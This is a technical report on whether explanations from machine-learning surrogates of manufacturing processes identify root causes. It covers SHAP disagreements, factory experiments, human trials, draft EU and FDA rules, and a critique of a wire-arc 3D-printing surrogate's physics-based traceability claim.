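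With y = 2a, the repair is to return the power to normal and leave the preheating alone, while y = 2b calls for correcting only the preheating. With y = a + b, correcting either one removes half the fault. If preheating is the real cause, an engineer who relies on y = 2a will lower the power and get another track that is 6 tenths too wide.

More records of the same kind do not help. The surrogate the engineer gets depends on the training method. For example, a penalty on the squared weights favours y = a + b, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

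An experiment that moves the settings separately does help. These are the widths each surrogate predicts:

| Power | Preheating | y = 2a | y = a + b | y = 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one step up | normal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| normal | one step up | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| one step up | one step up | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second row alone would decide between the surrogates if tracks were perfectly repeatable, but real tracks vary. The engineer therefore prints several at each combination, in random order so that a slow change, such as a dirtying lens, doesn't line up with one of the settings. If tracks printed at identical settings have a standard deviation of 1, four tracks per combination give the effect of power with a standard error of 0.5. The three surrogates predict effects of 2, 1 and 0, so sixteen tracks would separate them only roughly. Doubling the size of the step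 doubles these differences without requiring more tracks, provided that the process still behaves the same way over the larger step. Running all four combinations also shows whether the two settings reinforce each other, as in the earlier formula with the ab term.

Physics can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the records equally well, without a plant test. The heat equation determines how much each setting warms the metal, so a surrogate that satisfies it cannot divide the heating among the settings arbitrarily. The surrogate must still relate temperature to track width correctly, and the records may be just as ambiguous about that relationship.

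### Why attribution methods disagree

The Shapley formula requires a prediction for a case in which one input is unknown, and there is more than one way to fill the gap. A marginal method fills it with values from the records, whatever the known input is. A conditional method uses only values that occurred together with the known input. For the track printed at a = b = 3, if the average setting in the records is 0, the two methods divide the 6 tenths like this:

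| Surrogate | Marginal: power, preheating | Conditional: power, preheating |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2a | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |
| y = a + b | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| y = 2b | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |

The marginal shares correctly describe each formula, but they depend on predictions for high power with average preheating, a combination that never occurred. The conditional shares use only combinations found in the records, so they are the same for all the surrogates. For y = 2a, they assign half the credit to an input that the surrogate does not use.

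*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such variants on five sets of financial, health and other risk data, computing all eight in the same way to rule out differences between software packages. The variants fell into families that ranked inputs differently, and none was best on every quality measure. Replacing unknown inputs with zero did best on a standard faithfulness test, which removes the top-ranked inputs and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. However, users rated the explanations this variant produced the least clear of the eight.

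SHAP variants differ in their choice of the value function v. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) support SHAP by citing a theorem that it is the only additive method with three desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the prediction. The theorem determines how to weight the terms only after v is chosen, so it does not determine which variant to use.

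A better reply is that the variants suit different questions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues refer to a distinction in the literature between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". An engineer who wants to know whether a surrogate uses preheating should choose a marginal method, and the conditional result does not contradict it. This resolves much of the disagreement but does not help find root causes. If preheating is the real cause and the surrogate is y = 2a, both methods attribute at least half of the prediction to power. Causal variants of the Shapley value also exist, but the user must supply assumptions about what causes what, which is often what the engineer is trying to find out.

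### A chip factory that ran the experiment

Senoner and colleagues tested their attributions at a Hitachi ABB Power Grids plant in Switzerland, which makes transistor chips in 200 process steps and tests them only at the end. They had records of 1,197 batches, each with 3,614 measurements and a yield, the share of chips that passed. The company rescaled yield to keep its real figures confidential, so the worst batch scores 0, the best scores 100, and the average is 82.1.

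The group trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict yield, computed SHAP values for every measurement in every batch, and added up their average magnitudes within each process step. Step 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, scored highest at 4.18, followed by step 166, an etching step, at 2.30. A second kind of tree ensemble ranked the steps nearly the same way (a rank correlation of 0.93), with the same top two.

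The scores alone were not enough to act on, because nobody could directly set the measurements in these steps. The company's engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work. The group then averaged the SHAP values for each machine and found one machine in each step that was associated with better yields.

The company split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and sent them through different machines in these two steps, with everything else identical. These were the rescaled yields:

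| | Poor etching machine | Better etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Poor implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Better implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Both changes helped, but the ranking did not match the size of the effects. Changing the etching machine alone raised the yield by 47.5, and changing the implantation machine alone raised it by 12.4. With the better etching machine already in use, the better implantation machine added only 0.3. Senoner and colleagues explain that the score reflects how often a problem occurred as well as how much damage it did, and the plant had used its poor implantation machines more often. The two gains also cannot simply be added together, because one machine cannot ruin a chip that the other has already ruined.

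This is good evidence that attribution can direct engineers to real causes. A conventional linear method, the lasso, identified only the implantation step, and acting on that alone would have left the yield at 50.6. But the evidence comes from a single batch, and the experiment compared the worst machines with the best, so its gain of 47.8 is much larger than the plant could expect on average. Compared with the plant's average, the two changes cut yield loss by 21.7%. The company later applied the method to another chip and reported 51.3% less yield loss after the change than before it.

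The surrogate showed where to look, but experts at the company identified the physical causes. They concluded that the poorly performing implantation machines shed particles and that the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers. Equations for implantation and etching would not normally include either fault, so a surrogate that satisfied them exactly could still have missed both.

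Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correlations and that confirming a cause requires an experiment. They also note that the method could not identify an oven that has always run at the same wrong temperature as the cause of defects, because the temperature never varies in the records.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a less controlled success at another chip maker. Its engineers wanted a decision tree they could read, so the developers used a more accurate neural network to improve a small tree. The most important factors were certain pressures and acid concentrations, and the time since the last cleaning. After an engineer began to control some of these factors more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The gain is useful, but it does not show which factor produced it.

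### Faults made on purpose

Another way to check an explanation is to create the fault deliberately, so that its cause is known. In *Machine Learning for In Situ Quality Assessment and Defect Diagnosis* (2026), researchers at Brigham Young University did this for refill friction stir spot welding, in which a rotating tool joins aluminium sheets without melting them. They made 300 welds under 30 adverse conditions, such as holes drilled in the sheet, grease between the sheets, worn tools and the wrong thickness of metal, as well as 30 control welds. They examined most of the welds with X-ray scans, polished cross-sections, surface measurements or pull tests.

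The researchers kept the machine's settings fixed and trained models on its force and torque signals. One model, a surrogate for the costly inspection, predicted whether a weld would pass and was right for 96% of the test welds. Another sorted welds into six fault groups and a control group with 84% accuracy. The test set held only about 50 welds, and because the split was random, nearly identical welds could appear in both the training and test sets. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle a fault that the researchers did not create.

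The minimum torque as the tool entered the metal was the most important signal for diagnosis, according to both SHAP and the model's own importance scores. This makes physical sense, but torque is a symptom of the fault. The useful repair advice comes from the predicted group, such as "tool wear", which is available only because the researchers had labelled the welds with faults they introduced themselves. Even a correct label does not establish what caused a defect, because about a dozen of the conditions never produced a failed weld.

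The agreement between the two rankings adds little evidence, since both describe patterns in the same data, and some of those patterns could come from the order in which the welds were made. The team made most welds in random order but ran conditions that took a long time to set up, including worn tools and contamination, one after another. If the machine drifted during the day, a model could partly identify a worn tool by the drift, much as the surrogate y = 2a uses power in place of preheating. Repeating those conditions on different days would test this.

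Attribution can also miss a fault in the surrogate itself. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examined a model of how ground slides sideways in earthquakes. One prediction broke a physical rule about groundwater depth, yet SHAP ranked that input last of four, with a contribution of only −0.12. SHAP is designed to divide a prediction among the inputs, so finding the error required a direct check of how the prediction changed with groundwater depth, similar to control engineers' gain checks.

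### What happens when people use the explanations

The best factory trial with workers concerns defect detection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a good board and a quality score from an AI model. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting where the inspected board seemed to differ from a good one. The analysis covered 48 workers.

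| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmaps did not slow them down. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, partly because they overruled it when it was right.

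Most of the benefit may come from the heatmap showing workers where to look, since they can then see within seconds whether a component is missing. When the group repeated the trial with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, so the gain did not depend much on knowing the product. The trial is strong evidence for showing people where a suspected defect is, but it did not test whether they understood the model or could find out why the component was missing.

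The same group ran a second trial in which 113 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, but the result was less clear. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists who had them overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. Their accuracy improved because they followed the AI more often when it was right. The heatmaps may have given less protection against errors because a shadow on an X-ray is harder to verify than a missing component.

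Later trials outside factories found that explanations made people more confident without improving their decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with one of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation or with none. No kind reliably improved accuracy. Three kinds, including the conditional one, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

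Explanations can also mislead people. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's when the AI was wrong. Among people without AI experience who read a text explanation, the rate was 73.3%. Among those with experience, it was 36.9% for text but 59.0% for bar charts, so no format was safest for everyone. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Haslgrübler, 2025), an eye-tracking study, found that people who had heatmaps spent less time looking at the input data, which may be one reason for such mistakes.

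Turning SHAP values into fluent prose may not solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of household electricity use. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. They raised confidence, but so did text with no useful content. The explanations also made it harder to spot forecasts based on abnormal inputs, which is worrying for factories because faults often produce such inputs. However, language models stood in for the human readers, so the results justify running the same test with engineers but don't show how engineers would respond.

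Practitioners may not want attributions. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts reviewing explanations of recommended machine settings consistently skipped the breakdown by input and went straight to the recommendation. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The developers removed the raw SHAP values and put a one-sentence instruction first. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) concludes that such attributions make sense to data scientists but rarely give operators something to act on.

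A short instruction such as "Lower the pressure to 165 bar" is easier to use, but it is good advice only if pressure causes the defect. From the instruction alone, an operator cannot tell whether the plant has ever changed the pressure without changing other settings. ITEA's *Explain Guidebook*, written for the process industries, warns that operators often do not separate the accuracy of a model from the quality of its explanation. They could therefore trust an untested repair because the surrogate detects defects well. One remedy is to add a second sentence saying whether the evidence comes from an experiment, a physical equation or past records alone.

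## What do regulators and standards require?

Regulators mostly require evidence that a model works in its intended use, and few require an explanation of its predictions. The demands are most explicit for medicines. The EU has drafted guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted a method for judging whether a model is credible, but neither was final in late 2026. EU law on machinery and AI affects a process surrogate mainly when people's safety depends on it.

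### The EU's draft guidance for medicine factories

Companies that make medicines in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors judge them against published guidelines. *Annex 22*, from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), is a proposed addition on AI. PIC/S, a network of inspectorates, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission from July to October 2025. The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari reports in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) that it drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026) record a plan in June to publish it in early 2027.

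The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it permits only models that stop learning before they enter service and always give the same output for the same input. A model that retrains after every layer, as Lu and Wen's welding model did, would fail the first condition.

A surrogate that reports its uncertainty can still meet the second condition. If it predicts 1.2% moisture with a margin of 0.2% every time it receives the same readings, it is deterministic in the draft's sense. Some methods estimate the margin by switching off random parts of the network, which gives a slightly different answer each time. These methods would fail the condition unless the builder fixed the random numbers.

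Both conditions may change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, for which the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and how manufacturers should validate them.

Most of the draft concerns testing:

- An expert in the process describes the inputs the model will meet, including rare ones, and sets the acceptance criteria before testing starts.
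- The test data cover every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of equipment, and there are enough of them for adequate statistical confidence.
- If the company splits its data into training and test sets, the developers never have access to the test set.
- The model performs at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs.

A random split like the one in the friction stir welding study could satisfy the draft's rules on independence, because each weld is a separate object. The results could still be too optimistic if many welds are nearly identical.

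The draft also advises against generating test data or labels, and requires a full justification from anyone who does. Its example is generative AI, but the wording seems broad enough to include simulators. That would be a particular problem for surrogates, because engineers normally test them against the simulations they replace. A manufacturer would therefore also need measurements from real batches.

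### Attribution and confidence scores

Unusually, the draft names explanation methods. During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. (LIME approximates a complex model near one prediction with a simple model that people can read.) Before anyone approves the test results, a reviewer must check that the model relies on relevant and appropriate features.

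This review can catch crude faults, such as a camera system that rejects vials because of a reflection on the conveyor, which a heat map will probably reveal. It is much weaker as a check on causes. In the earlier example where operators always raised laser power and preheating together, a reviewer would accept either setting as relevant to track width, so all three surrogates would pass, whichever setting was the real cause. The draft also does not specify which variant of SHAP to use.

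The draft's section on confidence is closer to what a control engineer needs. The system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable, and the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low. But the section doesn't require anyone to check that the scores are calibrated.

### The FDA's credibility framework

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance in a particular context of use. Its recommendations bind neither the agency nor companies, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), from FDA's drug centre, lists a separate draft planned for 2026 on AI quality in pharmaceutical manufacturing.

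The framework has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role and the other evidence that will contribute to the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

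Model risk combines model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the FDA's examples, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium. In another example, a model's output alone determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that might cause a life-threatening reaction, so influence, consequence and risk are all high.

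The amount of evidence needed rises with the model's risk. For a high-risk model, the FDA may request a description of the architecture, parameters and training data, the reasons for choosing that model type, and its known limitations. It may also request measures of how well predictions agree with observations on independent test data, with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the evaluation should cover their joint performance.

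The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Its remedy is "methodological transparency", which means describing how the company developed the model. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, add training data or add controls to reduce the risk. It can also change the type of model, or revise or abandon that use of the model, but the FDA does not list explaining the predictions better as an option.

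### One surrogate in two uses

Suppose a manufacturer freeze-dries a medicine in vials, and too much leftover moisture would spoil it. A surrogate estimates the moisture from temperature and pressure readings in the dryer. In one use, the estimate helps an operator decide when to stop drying, and a laboratory measures the moisture in sample vials before the manufacturer releases the batch. In the other, the manufacturer releases the batch based on the estimate alone.

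By analogy with the FDA's examples, the two uses compare like this:

| | Advising an operator | Releasing the batch without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence (FDA) | Low | High |
| Decision consequence (FDA) | High | High |
| Model risk (FDA) | Medium | High |
| Testing (draft Annex 22) | Can be lighter if the company monitors the operator | Full |
| Explanation (draft Annex 22) | Feature attribution during testing, if the use is critical | Feature attribution during testing |

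The FDA rates the consequence without regard to how the company uses the model, so it is the same in both columns. The explanation required is also much the same, but more evidence of performance is needed, and the increase can be large.

A surrogate that replaces the release test has to perform at least as well as the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory misses 1 in 100 batches that are too moist. A surrogate with the same miss rate would catch all of n such batches with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. To show with 95% confidence that the surrogate misses less than 1%, the company would therefore need 299 batches that are too moist, and the surrogate would have to catch them all. Neither draft prescribes this calculation. But a good factory makes few faulty batches, so the company would have to produce some deliberately or find a measure that needs fewer of them,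 such as the size of the surrogate's errors in predicted moisture.

Advisory use is easier to justify, but it puts part of the burden on the operator. Under the draft annex, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the decision must monitor that person's performance and keep records. Bhandari describes a client whose model rated the risk of problems at its factories. The model was trained at a site that makes sterile products, and at a packaging site it rated every problem low or medium because words it had learned, such as "sterile", were absent. Staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable. Bhandari and the client found the fault only when they compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account, but it is a good reason not to treat an operator's approval as a substitute for testing.

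Section 211.110 of the US federal drug regulations is binding and requires manufacturers to control in-process materials and to test or examine them (Arnold & Porter, 2025). FDA's *Considerations for Complying with 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), also a draft, covers the use of process models under this rule. According to GMP Insiders' *FDA Draft Guidance*, the draft recommends pairing these models with tests or process monitoring because a model alone may miss unplanned disturbances.

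Industry groups disagreed, arguing that process models alone are sufficient for assessing whether a batch is uniform and that refusing to accept them could hold back new methods (Eglovitch, 2025, *Advanced manufacturing*). The two positions may be closer than they sound, since the draft accepts monitoring as an alternative to testing material. A surrogate might detect a leaking door seal from live pressure readings, but it cannot do so from the dryer's settings alone.

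A separate rule, section 211.165, requires a laboratory determination that each batch meets its final specifications before release. To skip the moisture test, a company would have to persuade the FDA that the surrogate's estimate can replace it.

### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machinery with such systems built in. A safety component, which can be software alone, performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near.

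A surrogate that chooses laser power is not a safety component if a separate interlock limits the power and cuts the beam when someone opens the door. It would perform a safety function if it were the only thing preventing a dangerous temperature. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it enters service.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws, or by having a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or the safe operation of an electricity supply. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products, according to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026).

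The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include predicting distortion or adjusting a laser, so an ordinary process surrogate falls outside the high-risk rules. The same surrogate could come under them if a company used it to evaluate workers, for example by scoring operators on how closely they follow its recommendations. For a high-risk system, the Act requires human oversight, an appropriate level of accuracy and enough transparency for users to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe a method of explanation.

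The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment. The maker of a learned safety component needs the amended text to determine whether the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation sets its detailed duties. Which of the two applies does not affect a surrogate with no safety function. The amendment's consequences for medicines were also unsettled in June 2026, when EMA recorded that Commission staff would report on them once the final text was available.

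### Engineering standards

Engineers had standards for judging simulations long before they had surrogates. These standards distinguish verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares the results with measurements.

ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, publishes a standard for heat transfer and fluid flow, V&V 20, that makes validation quantitative. The comparison error is E = S − D, where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. The uncertainty of the comparison is

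u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

where the three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. Suppose a simulation gives 812 °C, a thermocouple reads 800 °C, and the three uncertainties are 3, 4 and 12 degrees. Then E is 12 and u is 13, so the measurement is too imprecise to establish that the model is wrong. It is also too imprecise to establish that the model is accurate to within a few degrees. An engineer who applied this method to a surrogate would also have to account for the difference between the surrogate and its simulator.

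Another ASME standard, V&V 40, covers computational models of medical devices. The FDA adopted its concepts of question of interest, context of use and model risk, and notes that ASME developed the standard specifically for physics-based models.

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk, giving explanation more attention than the ASME standards do. It also covers equipment that an AI system controls and a conventional safety function keeps safe. The laser with a separate interlock is an example, and its safety case can rely on the interlock even if nobody understands the surrogate.

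### Physics in the model as evidence

None of these texts treats physics in a model as evidence that the model is interpretable. EMA's *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024) comes closest, sorting process models into mechanistic, empirical and hybrid types. The industry federation EFPIA objected that the paper does not go on to use the distinction, for example to set different expectations for validation or extrapolation. The ASME standards require a comparison with measurements even for models made entirely of physical equations.

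A company can still use physics in its case to a regulator. The FDA may ask why the company chose a type of model, and a governing equation is a good reason to expect sensible predictions between tested conditions. The equation's residual could also help trigger the "undecided" response in the draft annex. If a surrogate returned a temperature field that badly violated the heat equation, the system could withhold the prediction and call for a laboratory test. A small residual would not justify skipping the test, since it does not guarantee correct temperatures.

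## What does a 3D-printing surrogate that claims traceability show?

Tian and colleagues' wire-arc surrogate forecasts the distortion of a thin steel wall up to 15 seconds ahead, while an electric arc is still building the wall from melted wire. They claim that a penalty based on the heat equation gives the model "physically meaningful intermediate representations", which let users trace how thermal history, stress and distortion are related. They expect this to help engineers find the origins of defects.

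The forecasts are accurate, at least on simulated walls, but the claim of traceability has much less support. One of the model's two main internal values is a predicted temperature, but the paper does not report how accurate it is. The other has no fixed physical meaning, and the model has no variable for stress.

### How the model makes a forecast

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 walls with finite elements, each with a different combination of wire feed speed and torch speed. The torch ran back and forth along the wall and paused for 60 seconds after each layer. They calibrated the simulation against thermal-camera and laser-scanner measurements of real walls. For each simulated second, they recorded the temperature and the displacement in two directions, vertical (z) and horizontal (y), on a 2 mm grid covering one side of the wall. They scaled all values to between 0 and 1, trained the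 model on 16 walls and kept 4 for testing.

The model consists of two networks. The trunk network receives the temperature history and outputs a predicted temperature, t, at every grid point for each of the next 15 seconds. The branch network receives the displacement history and outputs another number, b, at the same points and times. The model multiplies b by t and applies a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

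Û = σ(b · t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Û is the predicted displacement on the scaled range. Each displacement is a single product of two factors, one of which has a physical name. In the standard DeepONet, by contrast, the trunk receives a location and the output is a sum of many products.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = α L_data + β L_trunk + λ L_pde

L_data is the mean squared error in displacement, and L_trunk is the mean squared error in the predicted temperature. L_pde is the mean squared residual of the heat equation, which the group computes from the predicted temperature with finite differences. The trunk therefore learns temperature directly from simulated temperatures as well as from the equation. The paper gives no values for the weights α, β and λ.

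### What the constraint changed

Tian and colleagues compared the full model with a version that lacked the constraint on the trunk. These are the average errors in millimetres:

| Direction and forecast period | Without constraint | With constraint | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, 1–5 s | 0.0323 | 0.0261 | 19% |
| z, 6–10 s | 0.0334 | 0.0287 | 14% |
| z, 11–15 s | 0.0445 | 0.0346 | 22% |
| y, 1–5 s | 0.0168 | 0.0165 | 2% |
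| y, 6–10 s | 0.0152 | 0.0149 | 2% |
| y, 11–15 s | 0.0195 | 0.0157 | 19% |

The constrained model did better in every row, but all the rows come from one forecast, which starts 1,192 seconds into the build of one test wall. The largest errors, which occurred near the molten metal, improved less evenly. With the constraint, the largest error in the z direction fell from 1.13 to 0.97 mm for the first five seconds, but only from 1.18 to 1.17 mm for the last five.

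The group does not report how much the errors vary when the same network is retrained from different random starting weights. That variation alone could easily produce a difference of 0.0003 mm in the y direction.

The group also doesn't make clear whether the simpler version, which lacks "the trunk output constraint", omits only the heat equation or the temperature error too. If it omits both, the simulated temperatures could account for the whole improvement. Separating the two effects would require training four versions of the model several times each: one with neither term, one with only the temperature error, one with only the heat equation, and one with both.

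*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Thermal Field Prediction in Directed Energy Deposition* (Hughes, 2026), a master's thesis written with GKN Aerospace, shows why repeated runs matter. Hughes trained three kinds of network to predict temperature around a laser, each with and without physics penalties, using the same three random starts for both versions. With all the training data, the penalties raised a DeepONet's typical test error from 18.2 to 20.5 K and made little difference to the other two kinds.

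For settings far from the training data, the penalties cut the DeepONet's error from 103 to 46 K when it trained on the full set, but raised it from 47 to 97 K when it trained on half. One very poor run without the penalties accounts for much of the spread in the full-data result. Someone who trained each version only once could have concluded either that the penalties help or that they hurt. Hughes left the laser's heat out of his equation, so a more complete equation could still help.

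### Temperature, stress and defects

The step from thermal history to predicted temperature is the easiest part of the claim to check, because the trunk's output is a named quantity and the simulation supplies its correct value at every grid point. Yet Tian and colleagues present error tables only for displacement. Their methods section mentions comparing predicted and true temperature distributions, but the accompanying formulas use displacement.

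The group did report temperature errors for a different network, in *Physics-informed machine learning-based real-time long-horizon temperature fields prediction* (Tian, Mu and colleagues, 2025). The maximum errors were 4.5–13.9% on simulated and experimental data, and adding geometric and physical information reduced the maximum error by about 1%. That network predicts 1.25 seconds ahead, so its results are weak evidence about a temperature forecast 12 times as long.

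The finite-element simulation calculates stress as an intermediate step between temperature and distortion. The surrogate predicts future displacement from temperature and past displacement, without calculating stress. Tian and colleagues obtained the stress afterwards by running a finite-element calculation on the surrogate's predictions for one second ahead. They report an average error of 2.3% and a maximum of 9%, at a corner of the torch's path where cracks are likely.

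That result could warn an operator that the metal is close to yielding. But the stress comes after the distortion forecast, so it cannot be a step in how the model reached that forecast. An engineer who wants to know how heat produced the stress has to examine the finite-element calculation, the kind of slow tool that surrogates are supposed to replace.

The paper does not trace any defect to a cause. The group studied the crack-prone corner closely, but only to measure errors in the predicted displacement and stress. The data include no cracked walls, and the group did not change a setting to test whether the model predicted the effect correctly.

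### Many pairs of factors give the same displacement

Multiplying two internal values creates an ambiguity. If c is any positive field, meaning a positive number at each grid point, then

(b / c) · (c · t) = b · t

A network that outputs c · t and b / c therefore predicts exactly the same displacement as one that outputs t and b.

For example, suppose the temperature scale runs from 20 to 1,520 °C and the displacement scale from −2 to +2 mm. A point at 770 °C has t = 0.5. If its displacement is 0.4 mm, then Û = 0.6, so the product bt must equal ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which gives b = 0.81. A network that wrongly predicts 320 °C has t = 0.2, but it still predicts 0.4 mm if b = 2.03. An accurate displacement prediction is therefore no evidence that the predicted temperature is right.

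The temperature error in the loss removes this ambiguity to the extent that it makes t match the simulated temperature. The heat equation also helps, since most rescaled temperature fields would violate it. But fixing the temperature does not give the branch output a physical meaning. It only makes b the leftover factor:

b = (1 / t) · ln(Û / (1 − Û))

Tian and colleagues say the branch encodes the wall's physical properties and response patterns, and they liken the product to a thermal load acting on a mechanical state. However, b cannot be something like a stiffness, as this description might suggest, because the formula requires a negative b for any displacement below the middle of the scale, and the stiffness of steel is not negative.

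The value of b also depends on how the group scaled the data. If adding one badly warped wall to the dataset made the displacement scale run from −2 to +6 mm, the same 0.4 mm displacement would become Û = 0.3. At 770 °C, b would then change sign, from 0.81 to −1.69, while the stress in the metal would stay the same.

The formula also determines what happens if the predicted temperature changes but the displacement history does not. On the original scale, raising the temperature from 770 to 845 °C increases t from 0.5 to 0.55. A point displaced by +0.4 mm then moves to about +0.44 mm, and one at −0.4 mm moves to about −0.44 mm. A point at zero stays there at any temperature. The direction in which heat moves the metal therefore depends on its existing displacement.

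Because the final multiplication works point by point, changing the predicted temperature at one grid point changes the displacement only at that point. In a real wall, hot metal expands against its surroundings and can bend the wall some distance away. The trunk can spread the influence of past temperatures across the grid when it forecasts temperature, but even with perfect values of t, an engineer could not use the product to trace how heat in one place distorts another.

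### A wall that cools and stays bent

Distortion matters most after the part has cooled. In *A Physics-Informed Operator Learning Benchmark*, a later study from the same group, Li, Mu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strain. Thermal strain rises and falls with temperature, while plastic strain, which occurs when the metal yields, accumulates from layer to layer and remains after cooling.

The product formula handles this badly. If a point keeps a displacement of 0.4 mm while it cools, the product b · t must stay at 0.405, so b must grow as t shrinks:

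| Temperature | t | b needed for 0.4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 770 °C | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 170 °C | 0.1 | 4.05 |
| 35 °C | 0.01 | 40.5 |
| 20 °C | 0 | no value works |

The division by t makes b rise during cooling even if the stiffness stays the same. An engineer who saw the rise might plausibly conclude that the model had learned that steel is stiffer when cold, but the rise alone doesn't show this.

At 20 °C the product is zero whatever the branch outputs, so Û = 0.5 at every point. On this scale, that means zero displacement, so the fully cooled wall would be straight. With a scale from −1 to +3 mm, every point would instead be displaced by 1 mm. Neither result matches a wall that has cooled into a bent shape.

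The same problem affects grid points that the torch has not yet reached. Tian and colleagues set the temperature at these points to ambient and the displacement to zero. If ambient is the bottom of the temperature scale, the formula gives the right displacement there only when zero is in the middle of the displacement scale.

The small errors in the tables are consistent with this. The forecasts cover deposition, when much of the wall may still be warm, and a trained network can output a temperature slightly above ambient. The working code may also contain an offset or extra layers that the published formula omits. But tracing how heat produces the final shape would require a term for permanent deformation that is independent of the current temperature, and the published formula has no such term.

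### Does the penalty express the heat equation?

A low residual is evidence of physical behaviour only if the residual describes the actual process. Tian and colleagues print it as

R = ρc ∂T/∂t − k∇²T + Q

where Q is the heat from the arc. Since the arc adds heat, the last term should normally be −Q. For steel with ρc = 5 × 10⁶ J/(m³·K), an arc that delivers 10⁹ W/m³ should heat the metal by 200 degrees per second if no heat flows away. The printed residual is zero when the metal cools at that rate. This may be a misprint, or the group may count incoming heat as negative, so the code could still be correct.

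The grid is harder to reconcile with the equation. Heat flows in three dimensions, but data from one side of the wall give the curvature of the temperature field in only two. The walls are 5 to 10 mm thick, and the residual leaves out conduction through that thickness and heat lost from the sides to the air. Away from the arc, a thin wall has nearly the same temperature across its thickness, so the missing conduction matters most near the arc, where the temperature also changes fastest.

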